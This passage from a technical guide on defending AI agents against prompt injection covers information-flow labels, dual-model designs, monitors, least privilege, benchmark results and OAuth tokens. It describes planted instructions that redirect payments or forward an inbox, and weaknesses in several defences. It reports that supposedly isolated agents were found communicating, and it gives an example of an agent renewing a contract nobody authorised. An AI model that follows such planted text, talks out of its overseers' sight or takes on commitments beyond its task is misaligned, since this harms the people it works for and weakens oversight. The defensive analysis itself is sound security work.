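Practical systems therefore need exceptions. Endorsement raises the integrity of data after a check, and declassification lowers its secrecy. Ordinary code can endorse the order number in a complaint once it has found the order in the database and matched it to the customer. But it has no data for checking the claim that a vase arrived broken, so that claim stays untrusted until a person or a model assesses it. The shop might declassify the fact that a refund is on its way and give the mail agent nothing else from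 the customer's file.

A system also has to track decisions, not only values. A program might pay a fixed €20 credit if an email reports a late parcel. Whoever wrote the email determines whether the payment happens, although none of its text reaches the payment tool. Girrens and Wang handle this by having every step that depends on a condition inherit the labels of the data in that condition. The €20 payment then counts as untrusted, even though the shop chose the amount.

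### Separating reading from planning

If one model both reads and plans, a cautious system will treat everything the agent does after reading a single untrusted email as untrusted. Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids this by using two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines them as a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never directly reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data and returns values but can't call tools.

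CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this pattern. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any outside text arrives. If an employee asks for a refund of the order in the latest complaint, the program might fetch the complaint, have the quarantined model extract the order number, look up the order and issue the refund. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks this record. An email can't add a step to the program because the privileged model never sees the email.

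But the email still supplies the order number. Ji and colleagues found that an attacker could change a value passing through CaMeL so that the planned tool gave access to the wrong person. A suitable policy for that tool could block a value from an untrusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on someone writing the right policy for every tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that tracking protects only the parts of a system it covers, and gives two examples of gaps in CaMeL's tracking.

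Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some kinds of work. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes an agent that repairs software after reading bug reports from the public. If the planning model receives no information from the reports, it has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files contains the bug.

Girrens and Wang's SPA system is stricter than CaMeL. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker applies the secrecy and integrity rules to the whole plan before anything runs. If the plan fails, the task ends without a second attempt, because the planner could otherwise use the checker's objections to revise a bad plan until it passed.

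*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the agent unmodified and places a monitor at the edge of its sandbox. The monitor immediately releases an action if its values come from trusted sources and its data is allowed to go to the destination. It holds most of the doubtful actions while the agent continues with a temporary copy of its files or a stand-in reply. A second model later decides whether to release each held action, when the agent's next steps may have shown its purpose. The monitor can't hold requests whose answers the agent needs immediately, so the second model decides on those before they leave the sandbox.

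### Rules that follow the whole path

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which addresses the problem of two hops. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces central rules that agents can't change. Developers label each agent and database as trusted or unfiltered, and label each tool by attributes such as how sensitive its actions are. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against the rules.

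One SEAgent rule denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. This rule protects the door lock. The lock agent is trusted and may open the door, but SEAgent refuses the request because it started with the search agent.

In the refund shop, a comparable rule would block every refund proposal that began with an email, and all genuine proposals begin that way. SEAgent can ask the user instead of refusing, but staff would then have to approve every refund, which would lead to fatigue. The user can also choose to always allow a given pattern, but this would permit honest and fraudulent refunds alike, because both follow the same path. If no rule matches a path, SEAgent allows the action.

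### What the defences cost in completed work

AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks take place in four simulated settings, including a bank and an office workspace. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. Three research groups used the benchmark to compare agents with and without these defences.

| Defence | Tested by | Successful attacks, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
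|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| KAIROS | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| SPA's flow rules | Girrens and Wang | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues | 39.1% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 68.3% (tool calls correct, on another benchmark) |

Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1, an older model, on 629 attack cases. CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions, so a deployment with staff to do this might complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both tests come from developers of competing defences, who had no particular reason to maximise CaMeL's performance, but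 the results are close enough to make a large drop in completed tasks credible.

Girrens and Wang separated the benefit of the flow rules from that of planning in advance by testing their system, SPA, with and without the rules. Both versions used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and wrote the plan before reading anything. Without the rules, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. The rules stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points, because the checker rejected about half of all runs. It usually did so because the plan would have passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. This looks like a poor tradeoff for most agents, but all four successful attacks were in the banking tasks, which are the closest to the shop's own work.

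KAIROS seems to avoid the trade-off. To find out why, Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version that refused every doubtful action. It completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks and was not measurably more secure. Holding actions for a second model to judge therefore recovers most of the tasks lost to strict refusal. But the second model also reads untrusted text and can be misled. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

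The attacks that still succeeded involved tasks where the user had delegated authority to a document, such as asking an agent to do whatever a letter requires. Handling complaints by email is similar. Holding actions also becomes harder when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, and those with two or more kept 62%. The benchmarks only simulate tools, so the researchers connected their monitor to them with an adapter and did not test it at a real sandbox boundary.

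SEAgent's row needs the most caution. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure attacks but used API-Bank, a set of 214 dialogue tasks, to measure ordinary work. On API-Bank tasks that need two tools, the score fell from 74% to 50%, a drop that isn't visible in the average. In a version of the test that counted false alarms, there were only two, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms but would also mean trusting a site that anyone can edit. They tested the confused deputy only as a case study. Their larger trials with several agents ran without the security rules, so they can't show how much work the rules would block.

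A defence can also add less protection to newer models. Both current models in the *aiAuthZ* test resisted AgentDojo's standard attack on their own, so on that test a defence could not make them safer and could only reduce the work they completed. A determined attacker will try other attacks, but an organisation that reads only the benchmark's headline figures could easily overestimate the protection a defence adds and underestimate how much work it prevents.

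### When a summary earns more trust than its source

Using a sub-agent to read untrusted text can make the main agent more likely to believe that text. The case agent might distrust a courier's web page that says "this customer is owed a full refund", yet accept the same statement in a summary from its own sub-agent. Anthropic warns that trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results, because it came from "us", creates a new route for prompt injection. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a related error. One sub-agent had checked an untrusted file without running it, and another had made a more invasive check. The coordinating agent treated the second check as authoritative, although the first had already established what it needed to know. The file was harmless, but the same reasoning would have led the agent to run a malicious one. This single case doesn't show how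 often such errors happen.

Labels can prevent part of the problem. In SPA, the software labels a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, regardless of how the planning model judges the summary. However, the label only controls which tools may use the summary, and the text can still influence an ordinary agent that reads it.

Jacob and colleagues would therefore let only typed fields pass from the reading model to the planning model: numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list fixed in advance. In their shopping agent, the reading model scores each product review for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the planning model receives only those two numbers. Across designs for shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, this reduced the success rate of injection attacks to zero.

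*L3M* (2026) shows how to measure the influence that can still pass between zones. In its example, a sub-agent reads a public bug report and answers with one of three fixed words. Whoever wrote the report can then convey at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence per answer, provided that the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. This limit no longer holds if the main agent opens the report itself.

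The same arithmetic works for the shop. Suppose a refund proposal contains one of the customer's three orders, one of five reasons, and an amount in whole cents up to €200. That allows 3 × 5 × 20,000 = 300,000 proposals, or about 18 bits, which is too little to encode a persuasive paragraph. A number without an upper limit would be less safe, since a long enough number can encode text.

Typed fields don't stop a false complaint in the correct form, and Jacob and colleagues don't intend their method to stop misleading inputs of this kind. The shop can reduce the risk by having code calculate the amount from the order, which leaves only 15 possible proposals. It can also fetch a parcel's status from the courier's tracking service instead of asking a sub-agent to interpret a web page.

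### Testing that separate agents stay separate

All these rules assume that information crosses between zones only where the organisation has authorised it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. An organisation therefore has to test whether its systems match its diagram of zones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to get past the boundaries, including by contacting agents they should be isolated from.

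The shop can start with a simpler test. Each of its twelve agents has eight others outside its own zone, so there are 96 possible direct connections between zones. If cross-zone traffic has to pass through the gateways, all of them should fail. A script can try them all after each change to the network.

Such a script would miss indirect channels such as a shared memory store. To find these, the shop could put a harmless, distinctive phrase in a test email and search the other zones for it. Anthropic used a similar marker after staff shared a working malicious prompt on the company's internal chat and someone pointed out that some agents read the chat. The shop's phrase may legitimately appear in the case zone if the complaint form has room for the customer's own words. It should never appear in the payment zone, where proposals consist only of typed fields, so any match there would reveal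 a channel the shop had overlooked.

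## Least privilege: deciding what an agent's task needs

The payment zone accepts requests only from the case agents, but someone still has to decide what the payment agent may do inside the payment system. The usual guide is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

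Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interact in unintended ways, and fewer to examine after someone misuses a privilege. They thought a design that violates the principle could still be sound, but that the violation was reason enough to review it carefully.

### Permissions granted, needed and used

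Least privilege involves three sets of permissions. The granted set is everything the system would let the agent do, the needed set is what the task requires, and the used set is what the agent does during a run. Excess privilege is any permission that is granted but not needed. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it has to ask for it, find another way or fail.

Suppose the shop's payment provider offers 40 operations, and the shop gives the payment agent a credential that permits all of them. A refund needs three: finding the payment for an order, checking whether the shop has already refunded it, and issuing the refund. The other 37 are excess, and might include changing the shop's bank details or paying a new supplier.

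An organisation can see which permissions it has granted an agent in its settings and which ones the agent has used in its logs, but it usually has no record of which ones the agent needs. Logs are a poor substitute because an agent may go months without having to cancel a refund and then need to do so urgently. It may also use permissions it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

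Excess privilege is still common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. To summarise one project's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

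Counting permissions can mislead, because some are far more dangerous than others. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unneeded action a weight of 1 if it is a reversible read and 27 if it irreversibly affects money or another party. Suppose 30 of the payment agent's 37 excess operations are reversible reads and the other seven irreversibly move money. Removing the 30 reads would cut the number of excess operations by 81%, but it would cut the weighted total by only 14%, from 219 to 189.

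Even the three needed operations may be broader than necessary. The agent has to issue refunds, but not €5,000 on an order nobody complained about. Surapani and colleagues therefore apply least privilege at several levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires a tool, which values the agent may pass to it, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

### Least agency, need-to-know and separation of duties

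OWASP's list for agentic applications also recommends "least agency", which means giving a system no more autonomy than its job requires. An agent with very few permissions can still decide by itself when to use them. The payment agent, with its three operations, satisfies least privilege fairly well. But if ordinary code can refund every parcel that the courier reports as lost, then under least agency, the shop should use that code instead of the agent for those refunds.

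Need-to-know is the military rule that people see only the information their work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder give it as an example of least privilege, which is broader because it also covers actions. An agent handling a customer's complaint satisfies need-to-know when that customer's file is the only one it can read, even if it can also delete the file.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar principle, "separation of privilege", with the example of a bank deposit box that takes two keys. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single deception is enough to open the box. In the shop, the case agent proposes refunds and the payment agent issues them, but if the payment agent approves whatever it receives, deceiving the case agent is enough to get a refund issued.

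### Why an agent's needs are hard to state in advance

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose its permissions from a list, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets its task from a request in ordinary language. The system has to predict the permissions from that request alone, because no developer anticipated the particular task and there is no fixed program to inspect.

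In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have no other access. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the whole discussion but no longer needs to comment. The system could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, text that strangers wrote in the issue may influence the new permissions.

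The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it chooses to do the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or collect a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans might produce a good report, but if the assistant starts with the outside service, a system that grants exactly what that plan needs will still grant more than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that its current permissions allow, and ask for more only if it finds none.

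Some of a task's needs become clear only during the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the legitimate and malicious instructions both reach the agent as email text.

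Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice the user has already authorised from information that would extend the authorisation. If the user has approved sending a report to a partner's contact, the agent can look up the contact's address in a trusted directory. An instruction in a document to copy in someone else would extend the authorisation, and a document has no authority to do that.

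### Fixed roles and tools for each step

The oldest way to set an agent's permissions is by role. All payment agents get one set of permissions and all mail agents another, and nothing an agent reads can change them. However, a role has to cover every task that any agent in it might perform. Noyan (2026) measured the effect in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using an invented company with six departments, 15 permissions and 600 sample tasks, and weighting each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Departmental roles removed only 27.9% of the weighted total that agents would have if each held all 15 permissions.

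A narrower method grants tools for one step of a plan at a time. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, give the example of a plan to calculate a total and then email it. The method works as follows:

1. A planning model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside data.
2. During the first step, the harness gives the agent a calculator and nothing else, so text that tells it to send an email has no effect.
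3. During the second step, the harness takes the calculator away and supplies the email tool.

Del Rosario and colleagues would keep roles as an outer limit on what an agent may do. As with CaMeL, fixing the plan in advance prevents unplanned actions, but hostile text from an earlier step can still end up in the email's body. Naming the right tools in advance is also difficult when the agent has to open Alice's email to find out what the task is.

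### Rules generated for each task

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent starts, then writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what values. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended blocking by default, because users usually notice when a mistake in a list of permissions blocks something, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let something through unnoticed.

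The rules can change as the agent works:

1. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need updating. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so text in the result can't influence the decision.
2. If an update may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions with certainty, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked.
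4. If they don't, the new rules take effect immediately. If they do, the update needs approval.

A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the current policy forbids. A planted instruction may fool the model into proposing a dangerous rule that allows new calls, but the rule can't take effect unless someone approves it.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of planted attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These runs used GPT-4o, an older model, with every expansion approved automatically to simulate a careless user. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial rules, which cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval,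 so reviewing them wouldn't necessarily lead to approval fatigue.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. It's also unclear how well the method carries over to programming. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that a request to fix a failing test doesn't also let the agent change the system that releases the software. But it notes that researchers haven't tested runtime checks of this kind in software repositories, where documentation often contains commands that the agent should run.

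Noyan uses a classifier instead of written rules. The classifier reads the task description and predicts which of the 15 permissions the task needs, and the agent receives those that its role also allows. The classifier has 355 million parameters and performed about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model. Roles and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions, three times as much as roles alone.

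This figure includes some permissions that tasks needed, and 23% of tasks in the test lost at least one of them. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its grants at least 90% precise, and no setting met both conditions. A better classifier might not help much, because a single permission, reading the database, accounted for about a third of the remaining weighted excess. That permission covers both harmless and sensitive records, so the company would have to split it before any classifier could grant access to only the harmless ones.

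The classifier is also only as trustworthy as the description it receives. If the shop gave it the text of a customer's complaint, the customer would help choose the agent's permissions, so the shop should give it a description written by staff instead.

### Limits learned from earlier runs

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which uses records of earlier sessions to learn what limits to set on an agent. It assigns each session to one of six types, such as summarising or web research, and learns by trial and error which tools to offer for each type. During training, it gains reward when the agent completes the task, and loses some for unused tools and much more for dangerous calls.

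For summarising, AgentWarden removed 73% of the tools, including every dangerous one. It also blocked all 70 attempts to run system commands in a trial of 500 tasks. On AgentDojo, however, the success rate of attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%, while ordinary task completion fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the attacks arrive in the results of tool calls, whereas their system controls only the calls. This can't be the full explanation, because Progent also controls only calls and stopped nearly all the attacks in its own test.

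Part of the problem may be what AgentWarden measures. Its main score divides the number of tools the agent used by the number it was offered, so an agent that used one tool out of 15 scored 0.067. The score doesn't measure whether the task needed those tools, so an agent that called every available tool for no good reason would score a perfect 1.

### How much excess five defences leave

Attack tests show only what happened in a particular run. If a model ignores a planted instruction, the test counts the attack as a failure even if the defence would have allowed it. Sharma and colleagues therefore built Ajar to check whether defences would allow calls that the agent never made.

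One AgentDojo task asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment to 1,200. A planted instruction tells the agent to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names permitted tools must allow both or neither. Ajar presents each defence with the needed call, the attacker's call and many variations, such as a wrong amount or an unrelated file. This produced 3,551 different calls across AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

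The table compares five defences with two artificial lists built from the benchmark's own solutions. One list names exactly the tools each task needs, and the other also fixes the values the agent may pass to them. Permission Assistant predicts what a user would permit, and AC4A has a model write one access policy per task. All five defences used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions.

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls refused | Planted attacks it would allow | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
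|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 30.0% | 2.6% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 28.5% | 7.6% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 12.7% | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| List of needed tools | 35.5% | 0% | 16.3% | not measured |
| List of needed tools and values | 0.2% | 9% | 0.2% | not measured |

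Limits on values account for most of the difference between the two lists. A perfect list of tools still leaves over a third of the weighted excess, because when a task requires a payment, the list allows payments to anyone. But such a list would allow only about one planted attack in six, so AgentWarden's 88.9% suggests that its six session types were much too broad for AgentDojo's tasks.

The first four defences leave amounts of excess privilege too similar to rank reliably, but they differ far more in how much work they prevent. The task completion rate fell by 35 percentage points with AC4A and did not fall with Progent, although Progent refused nearly a tenth of the needed calls. Progent gives the agent the reason for each refusal, which may have helped the agent find another way to complete the task. A defence can evidently remove most excess privilege without making the agent less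 useful, but only if its rules fit the task.

Auto mode allows more calls because it looks for risky actions rather than unneeded ones. Some of the unneeded calls, such as checking an account balance, are harmless, though the weighting reduces their influence. AgentDojo's checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules for deciding what a task needs.

None of these defences is fully consistent, because a model writes the policies or makes the decisions. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with identical input, AC4A's excess ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, all four defences that could use it refused more of the needed calls. An organisation that wants predictable limits can generate a policy once, have someone review it and reuse it for every task of that kind. This suits the refund shop, whose tasks hardly vary.

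### Permissions that are dangerous together

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one of the shop's agents might be allowed to update a customer's stored card and to send refunds to that card. The first permission alone doesn't let the agent move money, and the second alone lets it pay only the customer. With both, it can replace the customer's card with a stranger's and send the refund there.

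A reviewer who considers permissions one at a time will miss this, but reviewing combinations is a lot of work. Forty operations form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The three operations a refund needs form three pairs and one group of three, which a person can check in a few minutes. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, fewer privileges mean fewer unintended interactions, and in practice they also leave fewer combinations to review.

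Where an agent needs more permissions, an organisation can prohibit particular combinations. Noyan wrote three such rules for his invented company. One removes the ability to contact websites from any agent that can read the database, except in the department whose work requires both. The rules had no effect when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

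Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. They failed because the department's role included both, so the rule took one away before the task began. Noyan suggests waiting until the agent has used one permission and then blocking the other. In principle this would have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, but he did not test it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose to make permissions more expensive as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. In their scheme, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan uses up a budget, and the agent sees the price when it plans, so it can choose a cheaper way to do the task. The price depends on how powerful the permission is and is multiplied by

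s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session has already acquired. If the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price. A property continues to count after the loan ends, because what the agent has read is still in its context.

Nobody has tested the scheme yet. A model has no natural reason to save its budget, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, so software outside the agent has to enforce the limits whether or not the prices influence its plans.

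Several agents can also hold a dangerous combination of permissions between them. If one agent could update cards and another could issue refunds, neither would break a rule against giving one agent both permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes that companies analyse, before deployment, how all their agents' permissions might combine.

### How far least privilege bounds the harm

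The argument that least privilege limits the damage a misled agent can do has three premises, each of which can fail: the agent can do only what its permissions allow, those permissions cover only what the task needs, and the operations the task needs can do only limited damage.

An agent may be able to do more than its policy allows if a restriction gets lost on the way to the service that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that only specifies permission to send mail. Every component works as designed, but the mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

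The permissions will rarely match the task exactly, so an organisation has to accept some excess or some failed tasks. The better defences in Ajar's test still allowed 8% to 11% of the weighted excess. Even the list built from the benchmark's own solutions blocked 9% of needed calls, though it allowed almost no excess.

An organisation can limit the damage from operations an agent needs only by capping their amount and frequency. The payment agent needs to issue refunds, so removing the other 37 operations doesn't reduce the loss from false refunds. The shop's caps of €200 per refund and 50 refunds a day limit that loss to €10,000 a day for each copy of the agent, but they don't limit the total. If nobody noticed for 30 days, one copy could lose the shop €300,000. The daily cap could also block legitimate refunds on the day after a product recall, when the shop may have far more than 50 to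 make.

A cap is harder to enforce when several agents share it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. If the shop wants the €10,000 to cover all four payment agents, the payment service has to keep a single count. It must also check the count and reserve a refund in one indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last refund the cap allows.

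Retries create a similar problem. A refund request that times out may still have gone through, so a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Conventional software gives both attempts the same identifier so that the service can recognise the duplicate. But an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for instance by splitting a €150 refund into two of €75, which the service would treat as new requests. It is safer for the shop to track how much it has refunded on each order and to count an unresolved request as paid until the service confirms otherwise.

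Even if all three premises hold, an agent can still do harm without exceeding its permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. In an example from OpenAI that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's payment limit. But renewal means signing a contract on the company's behalf, which nobody has authorised the agent to do.

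The agent goes ahead because the renewal seems to help with its task, whereas an employee would probably have asked a manager. A payment limit low enough to stop the renewal would also block ordinary invoices of the same size. Requiring every payment to match an approved purchase order would stop it, but only if someone had thought to write that rule. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment, so that routine invoices go through and the renewal waits for a person to approve it.

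## API scopes and access tokens

In Zhou and Zhang's example, the restriction to Alice failed because it never reached the mail service. A service can enforce an agent's permissions only if it receives them in a form it can check. This is usually an access token issued under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service.

OAuth divides the work between three programs. The client, here the agent's harness, requests access. An authorisation server decides whether to grant it and, if so, issues a token. The resource server, such as the shop's payment service, checks the token that comes with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how this applies to agents. If an agent works for a person, that person logs in to the authorisation server and approves the access, so the agent never needs the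 person's password. An agent that works on its own behalf proves its own identity. In both cases the credentials must never reach the language model, since prompt injection could get it to disclose them.

### The fields of a token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short records with named fields and the authorisation server's digital signature. The payment service can verify the signature without contacting anyone, and changing any field makes the signature invalid. The shop's authorisation server might issue this token at 10:00 for a refund on order 4417:

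| Field | Value | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's authorisation server | The service trusts this issuer |
| Subject (`sub`) | The refund desk | The refund desk may pay refunds |
| Acting agent (`client_id` or `act`) | Payment agent, copy 2 | This agent may act for the refund desk |
| Audience (`aud`) | The payment service | The token is for this service |
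| Scope (`scope`) | `refunds:create` | The request is for a refund |
| Authorisation details | Order 4417, at most €200 | The order matches and the amount is within the limit |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 | The time has not passed |

A request at 10:05 to refund €150 on order 4417 passes every check. A request for €250 fails, as does any request about order 4418. The courier's website would reject the token because it was issued for a different audience.

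The token's subject is the refund desk because a customer may ask for a refund but may not issue one. If the token named the customer instead, the payment service would have to reject it or treat customers as authorized to issue their own refunds.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, recommends requiring the sender to also prove possession of a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. API keys are worse than bearer tokens in most respects because they typically give broad access to a service, don't prove who is calling and stay valid for a long time.

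### Limits that do not fit in a scope

A scope is usually a short label such as `refunds:create`. It separates issuing refunds from reading orders, but it doesn't distinguish a €15 refund from a €5,000 one. The shop could define a separate scope for refunds up to €200, but defining one for every order would be impractical.

RFC 9396, the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe the access it wants in structured fields, such as an order number and a maximum amount. According to NIST, concern about coarse, static scopes prompted the standard. The shop's token includes such fields, but they only help if the payment service reads them. A service that checks only the scope would accept the token for any refund.

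A transaction token is narrower than an access token. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. To prevent this, a service can exchange the access token it receives for a transaction token, which fixes details such as the amount. Only the transaction token then travels between the service's internal components. An attacker who finds it can't change the amount or use it for another transaction.

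Even a detailed token's permissions are fixed when the server issues it, but some limits depend on what happens later. The shop's token permits up to €200 on order 4417, so an agent could use it twice to refund €150 each time. A gateway or the payment service therefore has to check each request against current records: how much the shop has already refunded on the order and that day, whether the customer who complained placed the order, and whether the money is going to the card that paid for it.

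These checks belong where the agent can't avoid them. If the agent can also contact the payment service directly, it can bypass a policy at the gateway. OpenAI advises companies to enforce authorisation separately at the affected resource, even when an agent holds a short-lived credential for a specific task.

### Token exchange and narrowing delegation

An agent that delegates part of its task could forward its own token to the recipient. Tools also sometimes forward an agent's token to the services behind them, a practice Kasselman and colleagues warn against. In either case, the recipient can do everything the token permits, and a leak at any point exposes the original token.

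Token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines, replaces the token at each hand-over. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The client presents its current token, Token A, to the identity provider and asks for a token with a different audience, narrower scopes and a shorter lifetime.
2. The identity provider validates Token A and applies its policy.
3. It issues Token B, which keeps the original subject and adds an `act` field that identifies the client as the acting party.

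The service that receives Token B can therefore see who is acting, for whom and within what limits.

Suppose the case agent may read the customer's file and the courier's tracking record for order 4417 until 10:30. It starts a sub-agent to check the parcel. The sub-agent's token might permit it only to read the tracking record, and only until 10:05. If Pₖ is the set of requests that the kth token in such a chain permits, the rule is

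Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ.

The new token cannot have a higher amount limit, a later expiry time or access to more records than Token A. Token exchange makes this possible, but the identity provider's policy has to enforce it by refusing any request for more than Token A allows.

The hand-over from the case agent to the payment agent doesn't fit this rule. The case agent may propose refunds but not issue them, and a chain that only narrows permissions can't produce one that its first holder lacks. Giving the case agent permission to issue refunds would solve the technical problem but remove the separation of duties. It is better for the refund desk to give the payment agent its authority directly. The case agent's proposal then only determines which order the token names.

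Practice often falls short of this. Red Hat reported in February 2026 that agents on its own platform typically authenticated with fixed secrets and obtained tokens that did not identify a user. Some tools the agents used relied on shared API tokens with broad access.

### Whose identity an agent uses

Companies disagree about whether an agent should act as its user, as itself or as a recorded combination of the two.

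An agent is easiest to set up when it acts as the user, because every service already recognises the user. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords and accounts. The agent then has all the user's access, and the logs can't show whether the user or the agent took an action.

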